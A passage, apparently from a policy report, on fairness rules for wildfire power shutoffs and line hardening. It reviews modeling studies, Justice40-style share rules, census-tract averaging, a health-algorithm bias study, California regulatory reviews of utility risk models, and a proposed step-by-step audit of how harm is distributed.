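Kody and colleagues defined unfairness in three ways: the largest running total of lost electricity in any area, today's losses weighted by each area's running total, and the gap between the largest and smallest totals. All three use amounts of electricity, not shares of what each area uses. Losing 40 megawatts therefore counts the same in an area that uses 100 megawatts as in one that uses 40 and loses all its power.

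The model ran on a standard test network of 73 connection points, 99 generators and 120 transmission lines, laid over a map of southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. It used real demand patterns and fire forecasts from June 13 to 22, 2021.

| Rule | Load shed | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Penalty for repeats (β = 0.75) | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap (β = 0.25) | 43.7% | 92.5% |

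The penalty for repeat outages spread outages much more evenly, with modest drawbacks. Unserved electricity rose by about 7 percent, and the remaining fire risk rose by about 4 percent, from 7.2 to 7.5 percent of the total.

The gap rule tripled the load shed. Kody and colleagues suspect that the model leveled down, cutting power unnecessarily to bring other places down to the level of the worst. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the gap rule, because its run gave fairness three times as much weight as the run with the penalty for repeats. With less weight on fairness, the gap rule gave more reasonable results.

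The tally would need adjusting for real use. Reducing an outage's weight by 10 percent a day makes sense in a ten-day trial, but weeks can pass between shutoffs in a California autumn, and after 30 days the outage would keep only about 4 percent of its weight. At 1 percent a day, it would keep about 74 percent. A utility that wants communities to take turns over a whole season needs a rate closer to 1 percent.

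Kody and colleagues show that a model can spread outages more evenly between places. They didn't look at who lived at each point on the network, and they left the effects on different populations for later work.

### Reserving a share for listed communities

For decisions about spending, governments have preferred a different kind of rule, which reserves part of the benefit for communities on an official list:

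benefit to listed communities ÷ total benefit ≥ 0.4

The rule reflects the view that places passed over by past investment are owed a definite share of new investment. But it doesn't guarantee anyone a good result, and a planner can satisfy it by preventing fewer hours of outages overall. A plan that prevents 100 hours of outages, 35 of them in listed communities, fails. A plan that prevents only 70 hours, 30 of them in listed communities, passes because their share rises to 43 percent, even though listed communities and everyone else are worse off than under the first plan.

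The 40 percent figure comes from Justice40, a federal policy that President Biden introduced in January 2021. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, tested how such a rule would affect shutoffs and the burying of power lines. They used a synthetic grid that imitates the Texas transmission network without revealing the real one. Texas utilities had not traditionally used shutoffs, so the case is hypothetical.

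Their model covers five days in June 2021. It allows $1 billion for burying lines at $7 million a mile, enough for about 143 miles, and requires every line in the highest risk class to be either buried or switched off. Without a fairness rule, it minimizes the total load shed. The researchers then added the 40 percent rule in four versions. "Benefit" meant either money spent or outages avoided, and the list of communities came from either the federal government's Justice40 screening tool or a social vulnerability index.

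They also tried a rule that protects groups directly. It minimizes

the largest value of (group's load shed ÷ group's demand)

across Hispanic, white, Black, Indigenous and Asian residents. The table shows the percentage of demand that went unserved.

| Rule | Everyone | White residents | Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22 | 1.12 | 2.52 |
| Smallest total | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
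| 40% of spending, federal list | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.07 |
| 40% of avoided outages, federal list | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 40% of spending, vulnerability index | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| 40% of avoided outages, vulnerability index | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Smallest worst group | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Smallest worst group, plus 40% of avoided outages, vulnerability index | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

All four versions of the 40 percent rule increased the total, as expected, since adding a condition to a model that already minimizes the total can't reduce it. More seriously, three of the four left Indigenous residents, the group with the highest losses, worse off than they would have been with no fairness rule.

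The worst-group rule cut Indigenous residents' losses by almost a quarter, and Pollack and colleagues argue for it on that basis. The rule compares percentages, so a large group doesn't count for more than a small one. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which group needs protecting.

In the last two rows of the table, adding the 40 percent condition left Indigenous losses at 0.75 percent and reduced every other group's losses. The worst-group rule alone did not produce this plan, which was better for almost everyone, because the rule is based only on the worst-off group's losses. Pollack and colleagues did add a step that minimizes total losses, but only after the model had fixed which lines to bury and switch off.

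Over five days, the better of the two worst-group plans gives each Indigenous resident the equivalent of about 16 more minutes of power and the average Texan about 9 fewer. Indigenous people make up less than 1 percent of the state's population, so for each minute they gain, everyone else together loses more than 50. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the added losses could count as relatively minor, since every group still gets more than 99 percent of its power, but they leave that judgment to policymakers. A utilitarian would reject the trade, while someone who cares most about the disparity would point out that Indigenous residents' losses fall from almost three times the average to 1.7 times.

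The benefit is also less targeted than it looks in the table. Even in the high-risk areas where Indigenous Texans are most concentrated, they are less than 5 percent of residents. A grid can't supply them without also supplying their neighbors, so sparing those areas mostly helps people who aren't Indigenous.

### How an average hides a community

Pollack and colleagues blame much of the 40 percent rule's failure on what they call the curse of aggregation. Official lists consist of census tracts, each judged by its average.

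A hypothetical tract of 4,000 people includes a community of 400 where 60 percent are poor. Among the other 3,600 residents, 8 percent are poor.

- Poor residents in the community: 400 × 0.60 = 240
- Poor residents elsewhere: 3,600 × 0.08 = 288
- Tract average: 528 ÷ 4,000 = 13 percent

If a tract needs a poverty rate of 20 percent to get on the list, this one falls far short. The community within it has a rate far above the threshold but doesn't appear in the figures. Listing the whole tract wouldn't solve the problem, because a utility could comply by spending the reserved money on the other 3,600 people.

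Pollack and colleagues found 26 Texas tracts that were in the state's top quarter for both Indigenous share and ignition risk, and in its poorer half, but were on neither list. They tried a third list based on low income and wildfire risk within Texas, and it also left out these tracts.

Under the two versions that used the federal list, more of the burial money went to Indigenous residents, but they lost more power than with no fairness rule, so averages can't be the whole explanation. Some of the lines in those areas would cost more than $100 million each to bury, so the money probably ran out before it had protected many people. Reserving a share of avoided outages instead of spending at least bases the rule on whether the power stays on, but with the federal list it left Indigenous residents with even more outages. About 40 percent of Texas tracts were already on the federal list, so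 reserving 40 percent for them gave them roughly a proportional share and little priority.

Naming groups avoids the averaging problem but may be illegal. Pollack and colleagues note that California's Proposition 209 rules out using race in this way, while federally recognized tribes often have special protections. A utility could also avoid relying on tract averages by using what it knows about each circuit, such as how often it has lost power and how many of its customers have medical equipment. This would identify a community that often loses power, without the utility having to use race, but it wouldn't show how poor the community is.

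### What is left of the 40 percent policy

President Trump ended the federal policy, Justice40, on his first day back in office by revoking the executive order that had created it (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Justice40 had covered at least 518 programs in 19 agencies, and the revocation also ended the screening tool that defined the list (Harvard EELP, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2025).

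The federal government has continued in that direction. In August 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency sent for review a rule that may end its analysis of "disparate impacts" (Bogardus, 2026, *EPA to trim environmental justice rules*). *Lessons from "Justice40" Can Inform Future Environmental Justice Policy* (van Deelen, 2026) describes new research on how agencies carried out Justice40, which found it easier to apply in some programs than in others.

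The same kind of rule still exists in state law. New York's climate law had set a goal of directing 40 percent of the benefits of clean energy spending to disadvantaged communities "to the extent practicable" (New York State Senate, *Investment of funds*), with a minimum of 35 percent (Utility Dive). An amendment that the governor signed in May 2026 (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, 2026) raises the goal to 45 percent and the minimum to 40 percent (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Budget Amends the State’s Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*).

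Both policies concern how governments spend money, not whose power utilities shut off, so their closest equivalent in wildfire work is the choice of which lines to harden.

### When outages can't be shared

The most practical objection to fair shutoffs is that there may be no way to share the outages among neighborhoods. Cutting power to one neighborhood during a general shortage frees it for another. In a wildfire shutoff, however, the danger comes from the line itself, so switching off a safe line in the valley doesn't make a dangerous one on the ridge any safer. If the ridge line is a town's only supply, the town loses power when that line is shut off, whatever fairness rule the utility follows.

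Rotation within a storm is just as hard. Crews must inspect a line before they switch it back on, so Pollack and colleagues treat each line as either on or off for a whole day. Even where rotation is possible, it can do harm. A utility can't deliver three-quarters of normal power to a house, so cutting power by a quarter everywhere might mean six hours off for each home, longer than many oxygen concentrators' batteries last. The shared plan would then leave oxygen users without power in all three areas, rather than in one under the concentrated plan.

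Fairness can still play a part in several decisions. When a utility switches off transmission lines and leaves a whole region short of power, somebody has to choose who gets what remains. Somebody also has to decide where to send inspection crews first and which lines to rebuild.

In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) modeled 24 hours of repairs after a disaster on a 33-point distribution test network, with invented vulnerability scores. Places that were still connected could get more power if the operator divided it differently, but an isolated place gained only if crews repaired its line sooner. No later division of power could make up for the hours it had already lost. By the same logic, a remote town served by a dangerous line needs hardening or a backup supply more than it needs a better formula for the day of the storm.

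Their rule is also more careful than most. It minimizes the worst vulnerability-weighted loss, but guarantees every place a set fraction of the service it would have had under equal treatment, and can cap the extra cost. Putting vulnerable places first doesn't always mean sacrificing equality or efficiency, since some of the resulting plans did as well as possible on both equality and need and cost less than the equal-treatment plan they started from.

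### Whether fairness costs safety

Kody and colleagues let fire risk rise by up to 5 percent and argue that this increase may well fall within the uncertainty of the risk estimates. This is a weak defense because an uncertain estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so a plan that accepts 5 percent more estimated risk should on average lead to more fire damage. A utility that doesn't want to trade safety for fairness can set the allowance to zero and use fairness only to choose between equally safe plans, as in the example of the three areas.

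Even then, fire risk can shift from one town to another, because a limit on the network's total risk lets a planner keep a dangerous line on near one town and offset it by switching off a line near another. The first town keeps its power but takes on more fire risk, while the second has the outage but is safer from fire. To judge whether that is fair, a planner has to record both outages and fire risk for each place.

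### How far the results carry over

None of these studies used a real utility's circuits. Kody and colleagues acknowledge that their network has so many generators and alternative routes that it can lose many lines and still supply most customers. Greenough and colleagues used a network of only 24 points. Those two networks and the Texas one represent transmission grids, but utilities carry out most California shutoffs on distribution circuits, which often receive power by only one route.

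A mountain circuit has fewer routes for power, so there are fewer plans to choose from. The one-point increase in load shed that Kody and colleagues found could be much larger there, or there might be no fairer plan at all. The faults in the rules don't depend on the network in the same way. On any grid where such plans are possible, a planner can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, or meet a 40 percent share by shrinking the total, and a tract average can hide a poor community anywhere.

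## Stating the objective and auditing the result

Outsiders can't judge a utility's fairness rule until the utility writes it down and someone checks the results. California utilities already publish a great deal about their models, but they don't have to show how fire risk, outages and years of waiting for grid upgrades are divided among communities. The argument for requiring this has four premises, none of them quite right as stated: every ranking trades harm to one group against harm to another; the terms of the trade are a value judgment; the people affected can't see or contest those terms; and stating and auditing them would improve decisions.

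### A trade in every ranking

Burying one community's power line first leaves another waiting, and a shutoff on a ridge may protect a town that keeps its power. The formula used to make these decisions determines how harms to one community are weighed against benefits to another, and leaving a harm out of the formula gives it a weight of zero.

Choosing the threshold for a shutoff rule involves a trade-off, even if the rule is based purely on danger. A lower threshold means more hours without power for people on windy lines and less fire risk for everyone downwind.

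The objection that some choices are right under any weights is harder to answer. A line that often starts fires, threatens a large town and loses power every autumn would come near the top of any sensible list, and arguing over the weights would only delay the work. The premise applies mainly to close decisions. Nobody outside the utilities knows how many of those there are, and finding out is one reason for an audit.

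### Facts and values in one formula

Economists might say that the prices in a risk score are measurements from surveys and studies of what people pay for safety, so the utility only has to look them up.

A survey of what people would pay to keep their power can't settle whether willingness to pay should decide who keeps it, or whether everyone should get the same price. PG&E's choice of one average price for all its customers was a value judgment, and probably a good one.

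Much of the formula is still factual. How long an outage lasts and how many people it kills have right answers, even if nobody knows them yet. Edison's fixed outage duration was a shortcut that was wrong for some circuits, and no view about fairness required it. An auditor has to separate errors, which better data can correct, from weights, which only someone with the authority to decide can change.

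The two are easy to confuse when a model makes accurate predictions of the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from health care.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. Patients who scored in the top 3 percent qualified automatically.

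The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and used them as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, and cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. So Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

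Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The software already excluded race, so removing it from the data would have changed nothing.

Changing what the software predicted helped. When the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent if it predicted chronic illness. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a score that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent.

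Part of this applies to outage costs. A utility that uses money as a stand-in for harm can estimate the money correctly and still misjudge the harm, especially to poorer households. An auditor can look for this error in the same way, by changing the quantity the model counts and seeing who moves up or down the list.

Several things don't carry over:

- PG&E uses the same price per minute for everyone, so a poor household's outage doesn't count for less than a rich one's. The health software's mistake would have a close parallel if a utility priced outages separately by neighborhood.
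- A patient with too low a score simply lost out on help. A community whose outage harm is understated gets more shutoffs, but it may also get more protection from fire, so the net effect could go either way.
- A hospital can enroll one patient. A utility can't usually keep one house on a circuit supplied while the rest goes dark.
- The researchers could compare each score with the same patient's diagnoses and blood tests. Nobody has records like that for the harm outages do to individual customers.

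The health study is therefore a good reason to check outage costs for this fault, but it is not evidence that the fault exists there. It also has no bearing on whether shutoffs are racially biased.

### What the public can already contest

Regulators set many of the values in public. The CPUC adopted the dollar value of a life and the outage-cost calculator in open proceedings, where formal parties can file evidence and demand data from the utilities.

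Outsiders have used that right effectively. In *Analysis of Utility Wildfire Risk Assessments and Mitigations in California*, Mitchell (2023) examined the three big utilities' models on behalf of the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a group from Ramona in Southern California. The analysis used only non-confidential data from regulatory proceedings.

One error was that the utilities simulated all fires as if they had started on the worst weather days on record. That is reasonable for branches that fall on wires in high winds, but a car can hit a pole on any day, so the method exaggerated the danger from cars, balloons and animals. Contact of this kind made up 47 percent of SDG&E's estimated wildfire risk and 39 percent of Edison's. The figure was 4 percent at PG&E, which had restricted its data to days with Red Flag Warnings, partly because of outside criticism.

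So the third premise is too strong, at least in California. Outsiders can find a mistake in a utility's model and sometimes get it fixed. But doing so takes a specialist with time to read thousands of pages, and some of the weights are still not public.

In PG&E's report on its July 2026 shutoff, for example, the basic count of customer minutes treats everyone alike. The company's shutoff tool then applies a "critical customer adjustment factor", which gives more weight to outages that affect people such as medical baseline customers. PG&E doesn't give the factor's value in that explanation. In the printed formulas, the factor multiplies the lost service and the financial cost, but not the estimated deaths and injuries, where medical need matters most. Elsewhere in the same section, PG&E says the factor applies to the length of the outage, which could affect all three. A reader can't tell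 which description is correct.

The effects of the weights are even harder to see. People can look up most of the prices, including the price of a customer minute, but a resident of Hoopa can't look up where the Hoopa circuit would stand in the queue if that price were different.

### Sabotage, lobbying and delay

The fourth premise, that stating and auditing the weights would improve decisions, faces three practical objections.

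A list of the weakest power lines near the driest forests would help an arsonist, and Vilgalys notes that utilities' infrastructure data are restricted for security reasons. But publishing the weight placed on medical need, or a table of outage hours by income group, would not reveal where equipment is weak, and utilities already publish maps of the areas they shut off. An auditor can examine the sensitive records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals.

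Lobbying is a more awkward problem. A town that knows which weight would move it up the list has a reason to campaign for that weight, and rich towns campaign better than poor ones. An audit that recomputed the rankings under several sets of weights would show each town which set to campaign for. The regulator can limit this by choosing the weights before anyone sees the rankings they produce, and by reopening the choice only on fixed dates. That wouldn't stop all lobbying, but utilities and consumer groups already lobby over the formula, and secrecy mainly excludes people who can't afford to join them.

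Delay can kill people. A utility has hours to decide on a shutoff, and no review should delay that decision. Hardening is slower, but postponing it still increases expected fire losses. The two invented burial projects described earlier would together avoid $105 million of fire loss over 40 years, so a six-month audit that held up both would add about $1.3 million in expected losses. An audit may take longer than that, given the long argument over the formula for PG&E's ten-year burial plan.

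Auditors should review past decisions while current work continues. Shutoffs go ahead, and the auditor examines them after the season. Crews start work on the lines that rank high under every set of weights, and only the disputed lines wait for a decision.

California's history also shows why a duty to explain isn't enough unless somebody checks. In 2012, the CPUC told utilities to weigh the harm of a shutoff against its benefit. In the revised draft of its decision on the 2019 shutoffs, the CPUC found that all three big utilities had largely failed even to identify the risks to the public, including obvious ones to people who depend on electricity for medical reasons. TURN, a consumer group, had asked PG&E and SDG&E for their analysis and concluded that neither had done any. The Commission suggested that the utilities may have shut off power more often than necessary as a result. Larson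 (2021), in *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*, reported that the Commission adopted the decision in June 2021.

The financial remedy was too small to deter a marginal shutoff. The draft barred utilities from recovering revenue lost on unsold electricity during future shutoffs until they showed improvement. PG&E estimated that revenue at $13.8 million for 2019. Its shutoffs caused 6.67 billion customer minutes of outage that year, so the loss comes to about a fifth of a cent per minute, roughly a thirtieth of the price PG&E later put on a minute of household outage.

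### What existing reviews test

The decision's more useful effect was on the reports utilities file after each shutoff. In its template for these reports, the CPUC (2021) asked utilities to compare the risks of shutting off power with those of leaving it on. In its *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026), it asks for that comparison for each circuit or segment. It also requires the numbers of medical baseline customers and of other customers with access and functional needs on every circuit that lost power. A company officer must vouch for the report under penalty of perjury.

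These reports test whether a shutoff did more good than harm in total. In July 2026, PG&E's tool gave a ratio of benefit to harm above 1 for all 24 distribution circuits in the plan. Earlier tests may have already removed the doubtful ones. But the tool uses the maximum number of people and buildings that the simulated fires reach, while it takes the outage from a forecast. The listed inputs also don't include the chance that a fire starts. If the tool does leave this out, it compares an outage that is sure to happen with a fire that probably won't, which makes a ratio above 1 easy to reach.

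Crews also report any damage they find before restoring power, which is a rough check on accuracy. In July they found none, despite gusts of up to 55 miles per hour. One clean inspection doesn't show that a shutoff was unnecessary, since two wires can touch and spark without leaving much trace, but ten in a row on the same circuit would justify a closer look.

Commission staff then review the reports, mainly for completeness. The CPUC's *2020 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post Event Report Review* goes through the required items and records, for instance, that PG&E had explained which weather and fire factors it considered. Staff also checked PG&E's reports on its five 2021 shutoffs against the CPUC's reporting rules, taking public comments into account. A utility could pass such a review even if it cut power to the same poor valley every year.

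The yearly data by census tract come closest to a test of how harm is distributed. Earlier records were too poor for this, and a brief on the 2019 shutoffs by the Initiative for Energy Justice (IEJ) recommended that the Commission change its reporting rules so that researchers could study the effects on equity. PG&E has since published tract-level files for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (it had no shutoffs in 2022). The files lack income data, health data and a comparison group, which outside researchers have to add.

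The most thorough published check on a planning model is by Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), the firm that later reviewed version 4. PG&E hired it in March 2021 to review that year's version, and it finished in May. Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues (2021), in *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model*, tested accuracy, chiefly of the ignition estimates. They used a standard measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

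| Model | Score for predicting where fires started in 2019 |
|---|---|
| PG&E's previous model | 0.50 |
| 2021 model, ignitions involving wires | 0.74 |
| 2021 model, ignitions caused by vegetation | 0.64 |

The new version was clearly better, and E3 judged it fit for its narrow purpose of showing where to focus work. The first row is the most troubling because, if PG&E's previous model located ignitions no better than chance, some communities ranked low for no good reason. The estimates of fire damage may still have put the list in a roughly sensible order.

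Orans and colleagues were also reassured that the model agreed with PG&E's own experts about which areas were dangerous. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that matched the experts' judgments would also miss any dangerous place they had overlooked.

E3 did not review the fire simulations, the shutoff model or the method of scoring damage, even though the damage estimates contain most of the value judgments and have the largest effect on the final score. E3 also asked for a list showing how the new model had changed where PG&E planned to work. The company couldn't provide one because it kept no formal record of its plans before and after adopting the model. So even a reviewer with inside access couldn't establish whether the model had changed any decisions, let alone who had gained or lost.

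Mitchell's study also tested accuracy. It found that the eight-hour simulations then in use tended to underrate the risk from remote lines, which bears directly on distribution. The simulations rarely produced a fire larger than about 20,000 hectares, although several of California's worst fires, including the Camp Fire, began in remote country and grew before they reached a town. Mitchell argues that a realistic model would spread the risk more evenly across the landscape.

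Other reviews focus on spending. California law requires independent evaluators to check each year whether a utility did the work in its wildfire plan and paid for it. The law on ten-year plans to bury power lines adds an independent monitor, whose work will begin only after the state approves a plan. TURN's testimony on PG&E's burial program addressed whether the money went to the riskiest miles.

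These reviews are useful, and some have been quite critical, but none is required to compare what happens to different groups of people.

### An audit, step by step

An audit of how harm is distributed could use much of the same data as the risk model. The utility should not choose the auditor or pay them directly, and the auditor should have access to the full model.

**1. State the objective and the weights.** The utility writes down, in a page or two, what the model minimizes and how much weight each harm gets. The document includes any weight for medical need and lists every harm given zero weight, such as smoke. If staff can override the result, the utility states the grounds for doing so and records each override.

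**2. The auditor recomputes the rankings under other defensible weights.** The regulator chooses these weights in advance. Suppose three projects to bury power lines cost the same, and the auditor tries three ways of counting the outages they would prevent.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire loss avoided | $90 million | $36 million | $27 million |
| Customer-hours of outage avoided | 500,000 | 2 million | 2.2 million |
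| Of these, hours for medical customers | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Benefit at $3.60 an hour | $91.8 million | $43.2 million | $34.9 million |
| Benefit at $10 an hour | $95 million | $56 million | $49 million |
| Benefit at $10, medical hours counted ten times | $96.8 million | $61.4 million | $67 million |

Project A ranks first under every weighting, so crews can start on it. Project B ranks above Project C unless medical need gets extra weight. The regulator can then decide in public whether medical need should get that extra weight, which is easier than debating fairness in general.

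**3. Compare predicted with actual outage length, by group.** A prediction can be right on average and wrong for every group. Suppose a utility predicts 24-hour outages on 100 circuits. The 40 poorer circuits lose power for 30 hours and the 60 richer ones for 20. The average is 24 hours, as predicted, but the utility has understated outage length by a fifth on the poorer circuits and overstated it by a fifth on the richer ones. PG&E sends customers an estimated restoration time, so an auditor could begin with those notices.

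**4. The auditor should use several comparison groups and publish them all.** In July 2026, 151 of the 5,186 customers PG&E cut off (2.9 percent) were medical baseline customers. That was below their share of customers across the company's territory (4.5 percent) and in the high fire-risk area (5.9 percent), but in the October warning their share was above both figures. An auditor therefore needs several years of shutoffs before drawing a conclusion. The auditor should also compare circuits in similar weather and publish the results with and without adjusting for the condition of the lines, since that adjustment can hide neglect.

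**5. Repeated shutoffs and years of waiting.** For each community, the auditor adds up the hours without power over several years, including fast-trip outages. The auditor also measures the wait for upgrades, from when a line first ranks near the top of the model's list until crews make it safer. This count shouldn't restart when the model is updated.

**6. Publish who gains and who loses.** The audit should show, for each group, how much fire risk the utility removed, how many hours of power people lost and how long they waited, with the uncertainty in each figure. The utility must then either change a weight or defend it by a set date. Without this requirement, the audit could be ignored.

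The first two steps need no new customer data and could start with the next version of a model. The third and fifth depend on records that the utilities hold and the public mostly can't see.

### The data outsiders lack

Vilgalys identifies two important gaps in the available information: the condition of the lines, and the utilities' own calculations of a shutoff's costs and benefits. Without those calculations, nobody can check whether the weights used in them disadvantage a particular group. PG&E's reports now provide part of the calculations, but an outsider would need every input and formula to reproduce the cost-benefit ratios.

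Records of fast-trip outages by circuit are also missing, as are records of the places where a utility kept the power on. The template requires a circuit-by-circuit list of only the customers who lost power. To see how a rule affects people, an auditor also needs the scores of circuits that came close to a shutoff but stayed on. The health researchers could find the bias in the software they studied because they had scores for everyone, including the patients it didn't select.

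Some of the data may not exist. PG&E had no record of how its 2021 model changed its plans, and nobody knows how many people die at home during shutoffs or which households depend on medical devices without being enrolled in a program. An audit can't recover those facts for past years, but it could require utilities to start recording how their models change their plans, and use health records to estimate the deaths and the unenrolled households.

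### Whether any law requires an audit

California's reporting rules don't require a comparison between groups. The CPUC's equity studies come closest, but they are only pilots. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 292, a 2025 bill, would require the CPUC to decide whether reports on individual shutoffs should include maps or statistics on the effects in each census tract. Including these would make the data available sooner, but no one would be required to analyze them.

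The Commission may not need a new law. Its staff write the reporting template, and they already ask for more detail in the 2026 version than they did in 2021. They could probably add a table comparing the customers who lost power with others in the high fire-risk area. An audit of the weights would be a bigger step, and the Commission's open proceeding on risk-based decisions would be the natural place to order one.

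The European Union's AI Act goes further in some ways. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Software that advises when to cut power to prevent a fire could well fit that description, while a model that ranks lines for burial over ten years fits it less clearly. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

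But the Act also requires many providers of public services to assess, before using a high-risk system, which groups of people it might harm. This duty is the closest to the audit described here, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. The Act's other duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Even once they apply, they won't cover a Californian utility that uses a model only on its own lines.
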